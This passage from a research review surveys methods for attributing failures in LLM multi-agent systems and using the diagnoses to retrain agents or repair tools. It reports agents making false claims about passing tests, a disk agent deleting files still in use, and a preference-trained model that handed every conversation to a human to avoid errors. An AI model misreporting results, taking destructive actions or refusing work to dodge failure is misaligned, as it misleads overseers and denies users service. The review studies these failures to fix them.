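- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time, says whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the record contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left. A record of 64 steps takes six rounds.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model didn't know the right answer to the original question.

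| Procedure | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

On the short runs, all three procedures did worse than chance at finding the step responsible. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent responsible, probably because the judge can compare what all the agents did.

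Later work has quoted 53.44% for the agent and 16.59% for the step as the best results. Both figures come from this table, but the first is for reading the long runs all at once and the second is for binary search on the short ones. The paper's summary gives 53.5% and 14.2%, which are averages over short and long runs, with and without the right answer. The results include two exceptions to Zhang and colleagues' claim that knowing the right answer helped in every case. In one of them, it lowered step-by-step accuracy on long runs from 8.8% to 7.0%, although it raised it on short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%.

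Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on what appears to be about half of Who&When, since its percentages fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones. The best score for the exact step was 52% on the short runs, by GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39% on the long runs, by Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs. With only 28 long runs, one run changes the score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. But the rise in exact-step scores on the long runs, from under 9% to between 25% and 39%, is too large for the choice of runs to be a likely explanation. Newer models may, however, have seen the labels in training, since they have been public since 2025.

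### Fuller records

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read. If an agent answers with the wrong date, the judge can't tell whether the agent misread its source or received the wrong date from another agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from these records.

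The researchers' own collection, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems, with the full prompt behind every step, the tool logs and each system's design. When the researchers hid the prompts and system details from a judge that could search the record, it found the right step in 17% of runs and the right agent in 54%. With the full record, it found the step in 30% and the agent in 66%. Hiding the prompts reduced accuracy more than hiding the system details. Letting the judge restart the system at suspect steps raised accuracy by another three percentage points for the step and less than one for the agent.

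TraceElephant defines the step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, that agent is held responsible. In the disk example, failure becomes inevitable at step 5, when the cleaning agent deletes the files, so the cleaning agent is responsible under TraceElephant's definition and the survey agent under Who&When's. Because the definitions differ, scores on the two collections wouldn't be comparable even if the runs were the same.

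In Magentic-One's runs, judges identified the decisive step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it fell in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad early plan shows no sign of trouble until later steps fail, whereas late errors tend to leave contradictions or error messages nearby.

### Longer runs

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. They look for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end of the run. In half of the runs, at least 48 more steps followed that step. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if each covered a two-night stay. Later agents planned around the wrong total and checked it, and one corrected a different mistake in the budget, but none corrected the hotel price.

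With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs. The researchers' method, RCTA, which needs no training, found it in 24.1%. RCTA splits the record into segments, has the model summarise each one and list suspect steps, and then retrieves the original text of those steps. Where one agent was acting on another's instructions, RCTA also retrieves those instructions, so the judge can assess whether the agent made the mistake itself or correctly followed bad instructions.

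RCTA named the right agent in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task would have scored 40.3%. It's also unclear which part of the method helps. On a sample of 200 runs, removing any one component lowered accuracy, but none of the drops was statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues made a benchmark called Traverse from 1,423 of their runs. Its annotators marked the first mistake, judged on what the agent knew at the time, so they didn't fault an agent for acting sensibly on a settings file that turned out to be out of date. They counted a decision as a mistake only if it also took the task off every path that could still solve it. Judging is harder on Traverse than on Who&When because the judge isn't told that the run failed.

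Among six models released by early 2026, the best at finding the first mistake were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found it in 26.8% of the software runs, and GPT-5.5, which found it in 32.3% of the computer-use runs. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in only 7.2% of the software runs, partly because it missed about two thirds of the failures altogether. The models were often close, however. In 49% of the software runs, GPT-5.5 named a step within three steps of the mistake, though it named the exact step in only 22%.

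The evidence is mixed on whether longer runs cause these low scores. Rahman and colleagues say that, within each domain, errors in locating the mistake are largest on the longest runs, but the figure meant to show this is still a placeholder in their draft. On LongRCA, every method did best on the shortest runs, but accuracy didn't fall steadily as length increased further, and the longer runs also came from different tasks.

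### Training a judge

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may contain more information about a failure than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read hidden states. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each step to separate the labelled mistakes from all other steps, then used it to pick the highest-scoring step in each new run. On Qwen 7B, a small open-weight model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of prompting the same model.

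The researchers conclude that models represent the answer internally but don't give it when prompted. Comparing the probe with the prompted model isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model saw none. A probe could score well by learning where mistakes tend to occur in these runs, or which agents tend to make them, even if the model represents nothing about the failure itself.

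Their second experiment is better evidence. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text it draws on, concentrate on the faulty step, while others mainly influence the answer. The researchers took the step that the first group attended to most and adjusted the second group to push the model towards naming it, a technique they call grafting. On the short runs, grafting raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2%, about twice what prompting achieved. The researchers still needed labelled runs to find the right heads, but the model itself then named the step. On the long runs, its accuracy rose only from 7.1% to 10.7%, which is one more run out of 28.

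Researchers can also train the judge itself. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 1,900 runs with every step labelled. They first trained it to imitate written analyses that matched the labels, then rewarded it for its own correct verdicts. The reward multiplies the share of correct steps Scout recognises by the share of wrong steps it catches, so calling every step correct earns nothing. Averaging the two shares would have given it half the maximum reward. They report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger models.

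Scout was also useful for choosing between attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, the attempts Scout rated highest solved 90.2% of tasks, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro picked from the same attempts. This shows that Scout is good at recognising successful runs, but not that anyone has used the steps it named to repair an agent.

*ReCast* (2026), another trained method, learns a representation of each step that is meant to make the root cause stand out. It ranked the root cause first in 84% of the AFTraj-2K runs, about 30 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Luna reading step by step. It beat the next-best method, ASCon, by only one point.

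Each row below compares two results on the same collection. Results in different rows aren't comparable because the runs, judges and definitions differ.

| Collection | What changed | Exact step before | Exact step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, long runs | Naming the agent first, then searching only that agent's steps | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| TraceElephant | Adding prompts and system details to the record | 17% | 30% |
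| TraceElephant | Also restarting the system at suspect steps | 30% | 33% |
| LongRCA | Retrieving suspect steps and the instructions behind them | 13.2% | 24.1% |
| Who&When, part of the short runs | Training a probe on Qwen 7B, instead of prompting it | 14.3% | 47.6% |
| AFTraj-2K | Using *ReCast*, instead of prompting GPT-5.6 Luna | 54% | 84% |

The second row is probably the most useful for a company debugging its own agents. Recording the full prompts takes little effort and needs no labelled failures, whereas the gains from training depend on many labelled runs that resemble the new ones.

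### When experts defend different steps

All these scores assume that each run has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a run often has several. In one example, an analyst expects an agent to search the web first and faults it for writing code, while another analyst considers the code a reasonable start and faults a later step. Both can defend their answers because they have different ideas of how the run should have gone.

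To measure this, the researchers had three experts independently mark every step they thought had led to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the marked steps, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement about decisive errors. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and nobody asked them to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. An expert with a low threshold for calling a step harmful will mark many steps that others don't. But even LongRCA's annotators, who all worked from the same strict definition, often disagreed. Pairs of them chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

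In and colleagues replace the single right answer with a ranking. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, orders the steps of each run by how many experts marked them. A model analyses the run three times, and its answers produce a second ranking in the same way. The score compares the two, giving more weight to the top places:

DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

Here g₁ is the share of experts who marked the step that the model ranked first, g₂ is the share who marked the step it ranked second, and so on. Dividing by the DCG of the perfect ranking gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose all three experts marked step A and one of them also marked step B. The perfect ranking puts A first and has a DCG of 1 + 0.33/1.58 = 1.21. A model that ranks B first and A second has a DCG of 0.33 + 1/1.58 = 0.96, which gives a score of 0.96/1.21 ≈ 0.80.

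Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings scored 0.58 over the top five places on Magentic-One's runs, compared with 0.24 for random rankings. On runs by automatically assembled teams, the scores were 0.80 and 0.42. From these results, In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from the benchmark's assumption of a single answer, not from the models' lack of ability.

The labels can't be the whole problem, because the models tested in 2026 did far better than GPT-4o on Who&When's original labels. A model can also rank steps well and still be poor at identifying the exact one. In the example, a model that ranks the wrong step first can still score 0.80.

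### One place to start

Even if several answers are defensible, an engineer still has to choose what to change first. MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps for repair, starting with those that every expert marked. Disagreement about the cause then matters less, because the engineer can make one change, run the system again and move down the list if it still fails.

An approximate answer can be enough for this purpose. RCTA's answer was within five steps of the labelled mistake in 37% of LongRCA's runs, which average 156 steps. In that 37%, an engineer could find the mistake by reading only the 11 steps centred on RCTA's answer. Totals over many runs can also be right when individual answers are wrong. On Who&When's long runs, all three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, which is enough to decide which agent to work on first.

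The reply is weaker when no single step is to blame. Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of their failed runs, and their scores for locating the first mistake exclude those runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which harm results from many actions that were each reasonable, and concludes that only the whole set of agents can then be held responsible. An engineer might have to change how the agents share information to fix the problem, and would be misled by a report that blamed a single action.

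If several errors contributed to a failure and no single correction would save the run, *DCFA* (2026) names the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. This works if fixing one error out of three gets the system closer to the right result, but not if either of two errors was enough to ruin the run completely.

A ranked list with the option of answering "no single step" therefore seems more useful than one label. It still gives the engineer somewhere to start, and it better reflects how often the experts disagree.

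### What a step label leaves out

A step label identifies where a run went wrong but not why. In the disk example, suppose everyone agrees that the survey agent went wrong at step 2, when it decided that nothing used "export_cache". If the harness cut off the settings file before the line that named the directory, the agent lacked a fact, and the repair is to show it the whole file. If the agent read the line but assumed that the report program was no longer in use, it misjudged a risk, and the repair is to make it check. If it planned to look only for programs running at that moment, it could not have noticed one that runs at night, and the repair is a better plan. The label "step 2, survey agent" would be the same in all three cases.

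Most benchmarks don't test whether a judge gets the reason for a failure right. Annotators for Who&When and LongRCA wrote down their reasons, but the scores count only the agent and the step. A judge can get full marks for naming the right agent and step even if its explanation would lead to the wrong repair.

Reasons also seem harder to agree on than locations. In Rahman and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed on the location of the first mistake with a κ of 0.73. Two language models then classified the mistakes people had marked. They agreed moderately on which of ten broad families a mistake belonged to (κ = 0.66), but poorly on its exact type (κ = 0.30). Because people located the mistakes and models classified them, the gap may not be due only to the difference between the two tasks.

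In and colleagues do score the reasons, using GPT-5.1 to compare each model's explanations with those of the experts. Five of the six models averaged between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10. GPT-5.1 was one of the six, but using other models as the grader barely changed the ranking. A high score means only that the explanation resembles what the experts wrote, and nobody tested whether the repairs it suggests would have worked.

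If a label must name an agent, it can't record that something else caused the failure. When a web search failed in Who&When, the experts visited the websites to check whether the information was there. If it wasn't, they still had to name an agent. LongRCA leaves out runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, so it doesn't test whether a judge can recognise them. A judge that learns only from labels like these is likely to blame an agent for every failed run, even one caused by an outage.

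## Attributing a failure before learning from it

Blaming the agent for every failed run does more harm when a company trains the agent on those runs. A wrong diagnosis can then change how the agent behaves on every later task, whereas in a bug report it may waste an engineer's afternoon.

Jiang and colleagues look for the cause of a confirmed failure before using it to change their model. Their system, CARE, trains the model behind the customer-service agent of Keeta, a food-delivery company owned by Meituan. Suppose the agent refuses a refund because a lookup tool returned the wrong order. Training the model on that conversation could teach it to work around the tool, and that habit would become harmful once an engineer repaired the tool.

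### What each label should change

Missing context, underestimated risk, flawed plans and external factors call for different updates, and a wrong label does different harm in each case.

| Cause label | What should change | Likely harm if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The agent looks the fact up or asks for it, or an engineer gives it access | The agent makes checks that don't affect its decisions |
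| Underestimated risk | The agent's estimate of the risk, or its threshold for acting | The agent refuses actions that are worth taking |
| Flawed plan | The plan, or the policy the agent follows when planning | The agent gives up a plan that works |
| External factor | The broken tool or service, while the agent retries with the same strategy | The agent repeats its own mistake |

The disk-cleaning agent had the information it needed about the report program, but its flawed plan still moved "export_cache" without updating the program's path. If an investigator labels that failure "missing context", the agent will learn to read more settings files before it acts. An extra check is useful only if its result could change the decision, and here the agent already had the answer. It will spend time on extra checks in every task and still move directories without updating the paths.

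A wrong "underestimated risk" label makes an agent too cautious. If success gains 1 and failure loses 9, acting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 0.9. Suppose an agent correctly estimates its chance at 0.95, acts, and fails by bad luck. If its trainers take the failure as proof of overconfidence and push such estimates down to 0.89, the agent will stop acting in these cases. Over the next hundred cases, it will avoid about 5 failures, which would have lost 45, but miss about 95 successes, which would have gained 95.

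Even a correct "underestimated risk" label leaves open whether to change the agent's estimate or its threshold. The agent that rightly estimated its chance of success at 0.85 but put the loss at 4 instead of 9 needs a higher threshold. Training it to estimate 0.78 would also stop the action, but on a similar task where the loss really is 4, the agent would then refuse an action worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25.

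Confusing a flawed plan with an external factor can lead an agent to drop a good plan or keep a bad one. If an outage causes a failure and the agent blames its plan, it may replace a plan that works 80% of the time with one that works 60% of the time. An agent may also delete directories because no program has written to them for 30 days, even though a program reads some of them every night. If it blames the resulting failure on an outage, it will keep making this mistake.

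Wrongly training on an external failure does more harm than wrongly setting a failure aside as external. It teaches the agent a false lesson, and nobody can look inside the model afterwards and see which conversation taught it. When trainers wrongly set a failure aside, they lose one example and will probably see the mistake again. So it makes sense to set doubtful failures aside, unless most of them are of one kind. Skipped checks leave little trace in a record, for example, so a cautious judge could set nearly all of them aside, and the agent would never learn to make the checks.

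### How CARE confirms a failure

Keeta's agent originally ran on GPT-5.4. To replace GPT-5.4 with a cheaper and faster model, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate past conversations from the GPT-5.4 system. The new model then began serving some of Keeta's customers, and the researchers used its failures with those customers to train it further.

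No program can check a whole customer conversation the way a test suite checks code, so an external frontier model inspects the conversations in stages. It first ranks them by how suspicious they look. It then writes an analysis of the most suspicious ones, along with some borderline and low-ranked ones, citing evidence for every conclusion. An independent reviewer then marks each case as bad, expected or inconclusive. Neither the analyst nor the reviewer sees which version of the model handled the conversation or what quality score it received earlier, because this information might influence their judgement of the behaviour.

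A low customer rating or a long conversation can suggest that an agent failed but can't confirm it. In one conversation, a frustrated customer asked about a refund for a cancelled order. The agent never told him whether the refund had gone through, and it showed him an order from a different restaurant. The reviewer concluded, on the second attempt, that the agent had behaved correctly. The lookup tool had returned no order number, and the agent's instructions then allowed it only to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. The list's first suggestion was the order from the wrong restaurant.

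### Five causes and their routes

Once the reviewer has confirmed a failure, the external model assigns it to one of five causes, each with its own route.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The model makes the same bad decision again, with the same context and working tools | Train the model |
| Instructions | The policy document or prompt is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Revise the document or prompt |
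| Tool, harness or router | Data arrives in the wrong form, or a request goes to the wrong place | Repair the software |
| Judge | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or the reviewers disagree | Recalibrate the judge and discard the label |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Restore the service and give no quality label |

CARE sorts failures by who has to fix them, so its categories differ greatly from the four labels. Missing context, underestimated risk and flawed plans can all count as model behaviour, while CARE splits external factors into several types. Its "judge" category has no equivalent among the four labels, although a mistaken verdict can damage training as much as a broken tool can. For each failure assigned to the model, a written diagnosis explains what the model should have done differently, which restores some of the detail lost in the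 broad category.

Where possible, CARE replays the failure while changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. If a clearer policy document removes the error and a different model doesn't, the document is the likely cause. Jiang and colleagues warn that a failure coming shortly after a policy revision isn't enough to show that the revision caused it. When replay can't isolate one cause, the failure keeps an "unknown" label or a list of several causes.

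Another of Keeta's conversations shows why the choice can be hard. A customer had paid for an order that the restaurant never confirmed, and he named the restaurant. The lookup tool returned an order from a different restaurant, delivered three days earlier, and the agent reported on that one. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction in its reply, but the order card on his screen still showed the old order. The conversation ended with a transfer to a human. The reviewer confirmed a failure, but it isn't clear from the published account whether the model or the tool caused it.

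CARE sends a failure to the engineers if the earliest fault lies in a tool, even if the model also made mistakes later, because the model made those later decisions on bad information. If the tool's stale result counts as the earliest fault here, the model will learn nothing from the conversation, although it could have noticed that the restaurant's name didn't match. This rule keeps the training data clean, but it gives the model little practice at catching bad tool output.

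### Cutting the record at the first wrong decision

When a failure is attributed to the model, CARE finds the first decision that was unacceptable given the agent's instructions and what it could see. It excludes later turns from the training material, because a corrected agent would never have reached them. If it can't identify one such decision, it leaves the case pending. Judges often miss the first mistake, so this requirement probably excludes many failures, though Rahman and colleagues tested judges on software runs, which are longer than customer conversations.

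Who&When defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. CARE instead attributes the failure to the first action that was unacceptable at the time, so nobody has to guess how the rest of the conversation would have gone. That action may not have caused the failure, but a verifier reduces this risk by rejecting any repair that doesn't correct the problem found during inspection.

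A frontier model, GPT-5.6-Sol, writes the repair, which is the smallest change that makes the decision acceptable. The model can see how the conversation ended, but the repair may use only information the agent had when it made the decision. In one example, a status tool returned "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The repair may remove that unsupported claim, but it may not insert the order's true status if that became available only later. For the disk-cleaning agent, a valid repair would be to check which programs read "export_cache" before deleting it. Leaving the directory alone would be an invalid repair if the reason given were that the nightly report needs it, since the agent didn't have that information. An agent trained on invalid repairs like this would learn to state facts it has no evidence for.

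The repair must also follow the policy in force on the day of the conversation, even if Keeta has changed it since. Each training example includes its own version of the policy, so the model should learn to follow whichever policy it receives instead of memorising one. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested whether it does.

### Self-distillation

CARE trains the model on its repairs through self-distillation, a method in which a copy of the model acts as its teacher. The student sees what the agent saw at the faulty decision and writes a new reply. The teacher is a frozen copy whose prompt also contains the diagnosis, the original mistake and the repair. At each token (a word or part of a word) of the student's reply, both copies give probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss at one token is

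ℓ = max(0, Σ q(v) [log q(v) − log p(v)])

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers the 32 tokens with the highest q(v).

Suppose the student gives "preparing" a probability of 0.7 and "waiting" 0.2. The teacher has the diagnosis that the tool didn't support "preparing", so it gives "preparing" 0.2 and "waiting" 0.7. The two copies agree on all other tokens. The loss is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.63, using natural logarithms, and training will make "waiting" more likely. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the copies initially agree and the loss is zero, so training should change the rest of the model's behaviour little.

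The student never receives the diagnosis, either in training or in deployment, so it has to learn to make the better decision from the original input alone.

### What five rounds of training achieved

Jiang and colleagues tested each version on 559 cases in which a simulated customer talks to the agent while a program tracks orders and refunds. A case passes if the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden, and left the order in the right state. The external model then checked the same conversations for failures.

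| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Customer satisfaction, compared with GPT-5.4 in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| After round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| After round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| After round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| After round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| After round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
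| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

The share of confirmed bad cases fell by more than two thirds, to less than half of GPT-5.4's. Nearly all of the drop came in the first and last rounds. In the last round, the number of bad cases fell from 23 to 11, while the share of cases passed fell by about a percentage point. The satisfaction figures come from real customers, but the final lead of 1.7 points over GPT-5.4 isn't statistically significant, so they show parity at best.

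The 1.97% may look better than it should for several reasons. In the last round, the researchers tried four versions of the loss and deployed the one with the best combined score on this same test. All four had fewer than 23 bad cases, with between 10 and 16 each, so the choice affects the size of the improvement but not whether there was one. The same inspection procedure picks out failures for training and counts them in the test, although on different cases, so the model may partly have learned what the procedure checks for. Engineers also repaired the harness between versions, which could account for some of the progress. Jiang and colleagues built and measured the system themselves, and they haven't yet checked how closely their simulator matches real customers.

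They also compared three ways of learning from the 280 repairs used in the last round. Training the model to imitate the repaired replies made it emit tool calls without stopping, so they abandoned it. Preference training teaches a model to favour the repaired reply over the original. The model trained this way passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases because it handed conversations to a human in the first turn. Only 1.88% of its conversations contained a confirmed failure, because it made so few decisions that could go wrong. The model trained with the third method, self-distillation, passed 94.1% of the cases.

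All three methods used failures that CARE had already attributed to the model, so the comparison shows how to learn from a repair but not whether attribution helped. To test that, the researchers would have to train another copy on all confirmed failures, including those caused by tools and policy documents. None of their ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a system) does this. They don't report how often the attribution was right or how many failures took each route.

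More accurate attribution means fewer wrong lessons in training. Suppose that out of 100 confirmed failures, 60 are the model's fault and 40 aren't. Training on all of them would make 40% of the lessons wrong. If attribution is right 85% of the time in both groups, the company trains on 51 of the 60 and 6 of the 40, and about 11% of the lessons are wrong. If attribution is right only 60% of the time, the company trains on 36 of the 60 and 16 of the 40. About 31% of the lessons are then wrong, and the company also discards 24 useful failures. An "unknown" label improves these figures if the judge uses it mainly for cases it would have got wrong.

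### Repairing the environment

Unlike CARE, which trained the model, *Aegis* left the agent as it was and changed its tools to prevent the kinds of failure the researchers had found in five sets of tasks.

When agents searched medical records, the tool returned only part of a patient's history, and the agents often didn't realise there was more. This caused about nine in ten of the failures on those tasks. The researchers made the tool show how many records existed and how many it had returned. They made the file system confirm the current directory after every move, because agents lost track of where they were. They also made an airline's booking tool reject changes that broke the rules and mark which reservations the agent could change.

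These changes raised success rates by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the type of task. The gain was 11.8 points on tasks the researchers had studied and 7.0 on tasks they hadn't, so part of the improvement came from fitting the changes to known failures. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, which are now old, and newer models may have less trouble with partial records.

The researchers also found that agents made mistakes in simple arithmetic, such as averaging a list of times. When they gave the model only the list, it answered correctly every time, so they attributed the mistakes to the other material in its prompt rather than to an inability to calculate. They had the tool compute the average instead.

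A failure is sometimes best fixed in a component other than the one at fault. In the arithmetic example, the tool that returned the times worked correctly, but having it compute the average compensated for a weakness in the agent. CARE's rule against teaching the model to work around a broken tool doesn't forbid this, since a calculation built into a tool stays correct when the model improves.

Removing one cause often exposed another. In 30 medical tasks, GPT-4.1 failed 11 times, and 10 of those failures came from incomplete searches. After the searches were repaired, they no longer caused failures by being incomplete, but the agent still failed five times. Four runs retrieved so much data that they hit their limit on length or number of steps, and one broke a rule. Someone counting the original labels would have expected the repair to prevent ten failures, but the total fell by only six.

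### Repairing the context

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, also keep the model fixed and change how the harness manages the information the model receives. Their method, ContextEvo, looks for runs in which a fact the agent needed was missing, degraded, buried under other text, or polluted by material that didn't belong. It then changes how the harness presents tool results, shortens the history, or shares information between agents.

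To check a diagnosis, ContextEvo returns to a decision, edits only the model's input text, and samples the next action several times with each version. If the edited text leads to better actions, this supports the diagnosis. The method resembles the test for missing context in which an investigator supplies a fact just before the decision. It takes much less work than rerunning the task, but it shows only that the next action would have changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish an effect on the final result.

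After two rounds, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 41.7% to 45.3% on 46 long command-line tasks and from 64.6% to 71.7% on 113 software tasks. But when the version developed for the command-line tasks was applied to the software tasks, both models tested did worse. A correct diagnosis for one kind of work can therefore lead to a harmful repair in another.

The researchers also tried turning past runs into written advice, called skills, which the agent could read when it needed them. On the command-line tasks, the average score fell from 0.417 to 0.370. In the 44 runs they could inspect, the agent opened a skill only 20 times, and even good advice can't help if the agent doesn't read it at the right moment. Sometimes the advice also distracted the agent from the overall task.

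### When to count a failure against a skill

Failures are also hard to attribute to stored skills. If a team of agents used six skills in a failed run, it can't tell from the failure alone which one was bad. Lowering all six ratings would underrate five good skills, and ignoring the failure would leave the bad one in use.

*AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure against a skill only if two language models independently attribute the failure to that skill. The two judges must also choose the same level of the team's work, such as overall planning or one agent's role, and their average confidence must pass a threshold. Otherwise the failure stays unresolved and affects no rating. If each judge wrongly attributes failures to a particular skill 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will do so only 4% of the time. Judges with similar training tend to make similar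 errors, so the real figure is probably higher.

The rule makes recorded success rates too high, because every skill used in a successful run gets credit without any check that it helped, while a failure counts only if the judges agree on it. Suppose a skill leads to 80 successes and causes 20 failures, and the judges agree on 5 of the failures. Its recorded success rate will be 80/85, or 94%, when the true rate is 80%.

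AECG also keeps two ratings for each skill: a long-term rating that weighs all results equally and a short-term rating that gives older results less weight. Each rating starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A skill with 20 successes followed by 4 failures that the judges blamed on it has a long-term rating of 21/26, or 0.81. If each new result cuts the weight of earlier results by 20%, the short-term rating falls to 0.43. The gap suggests that the skill used to work and no longer does, perhaps because a tool has changed.

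AECG first reviews skills that have deteriorated and that influence many later decisions. If a skill fails only in certain situations, AECG restricts it to other situations. If it fails everywhere, AECG rewrites it. Agents can use the new version only if it fixes all the failures used for testing and does about as well as the old one on past successes.

AECG outscored every other tested memory method in 11 of 12 combinations of benchmark and multi-agent system, by up to 10.23 percentage points. Letting skills move freely between levels of the team's work reduced accuracy by up to 16.89 points, so a lesson one agent learned in one role can hurt performance when the whole team applies it. Neither figure isolates the effect of requiring two judges to agree.

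### Do diagnosed failures teach more?

The best way to find out whether diagnoses help would be to train two copies of an agent on the same failures, one with diagnoses and one without. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this with command-line agents.

A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on 2,017 tasks while a larger model checked every step. When the checker found a mistake, a teacher model corrected it so that the run could continue and reveal later mistakes. This process found 12,746 mistakes, which another model sorted by type. Eight types made up 52.1% of the total, and the most common was making false claims about tests. At least one of the eight occurred in 75.4% of the tasks.

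MiRL then restarted the small model just before a mistake of one of these types and let it finish the task. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed the task's tests and a judge confirmed that the model had avoided that type of mistake in its first five steps. On new examples, the trained model made the targeted mistakes 43% to 57% less often, depending on which of two judges counted them.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same number of tasks, 189, but started each attempt from the beginning and rewarded only the final result. MiRL beat this method and two others by at least 4.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench Lite and 2.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 51.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, while a published model trained on 14,600 tasks scored 47.4%, and it needed only 35% as many attempts as that model.

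This is the best evidence here that models learn more from diagnosed failures, but the comparison changes several things at once. The other methods used randomly selected tasks, whereas MiRL used tasks where the model had made common mistakes. MiRL also started in the middle of a task, with less left to do. The result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is more trustworthy than the one on Terminal-Bench Lite, because the researchers used Lite scores to choose which stage of training to keep. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so the 2.2-point lead amounts to about two tasks.

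When the method's two main parts were measured separately on Terminal-Bench Lite, starting just before a known mistake contributed 7.9 points and rewarding the model for avoiding the mistake contributed 6.5. The second figure bears more directly on the value of a diagnosis, because the judge has to know which mistake to look for. A stricter test would shuffle the labels, so the judge looked for a type of mistake that hadn't occurred at that point. If the model still improved as much, the benefit would come from having an extra judge rather than from the diagnosis.

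ContextEvo tests its system without the step that checks diagnoses. The table gives scores on the 46 command-line tasks, split into those the system learned from and those it never saw.

| Version | Tasks it learned from | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| Full ContextEvo | 47.0% | 43.1% |
| Without replaying decisions | 48.6% | 35.3% |
| Without comparing several runs | 40.5% | 44.1% |

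Without replay, the agent did slightly better on the tasks it had learned from but much worse on new ones, where it fell below the original harness. This pattern would be expected if unchecked diagnoses explained particular failures without finding their general cause. But the overall scores imply only about 26 new tasks, so a drop of 7.8 points equals the full score on two of them. Leaving out the comparison between runs improved the score on new tasks by a point, which suggests that differences that small are noise.

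Another limit of MiRL is that it can learn only from mistakes it can replay. When its researchers reran the commands leading up to 640 mistakes, every command gave its original output in only 219 cases, or 34%. The researchers discarded the other cases, in which the output depended on things like the time or the network. Their agent therefore got little practice in unpredictable environments, where it is hardest to tell the agent's mistakes from bad luck.

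## Learning from outcomes without cause labels

A company can also train an agent on the results of its attempts alone, without diagnosing any of its failures.

### The case for skipping the diagnosis

Diagnosis takes a lot of work. The experts who labelled Who&When needed about 27 minutes per run, and at that rate 10,000 runs would take more than 4,500 hours. A model is faster, but training produces many steps to judge. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer and had a second model judge each step three times. Each update to the agent used 12 tasks, with eight attempts per task and up to 30 steps per attempt, so one update could require 8,640 judgements.

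Many of the judgements may be wrong. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, Wang and colleagues' initial judge assessed 47.0% of steps correctly, no better than chance. A different judge assessed 86.0% of steps correctly on computer tasks. These figures are approximate because a stronger model supplied the reference answers.

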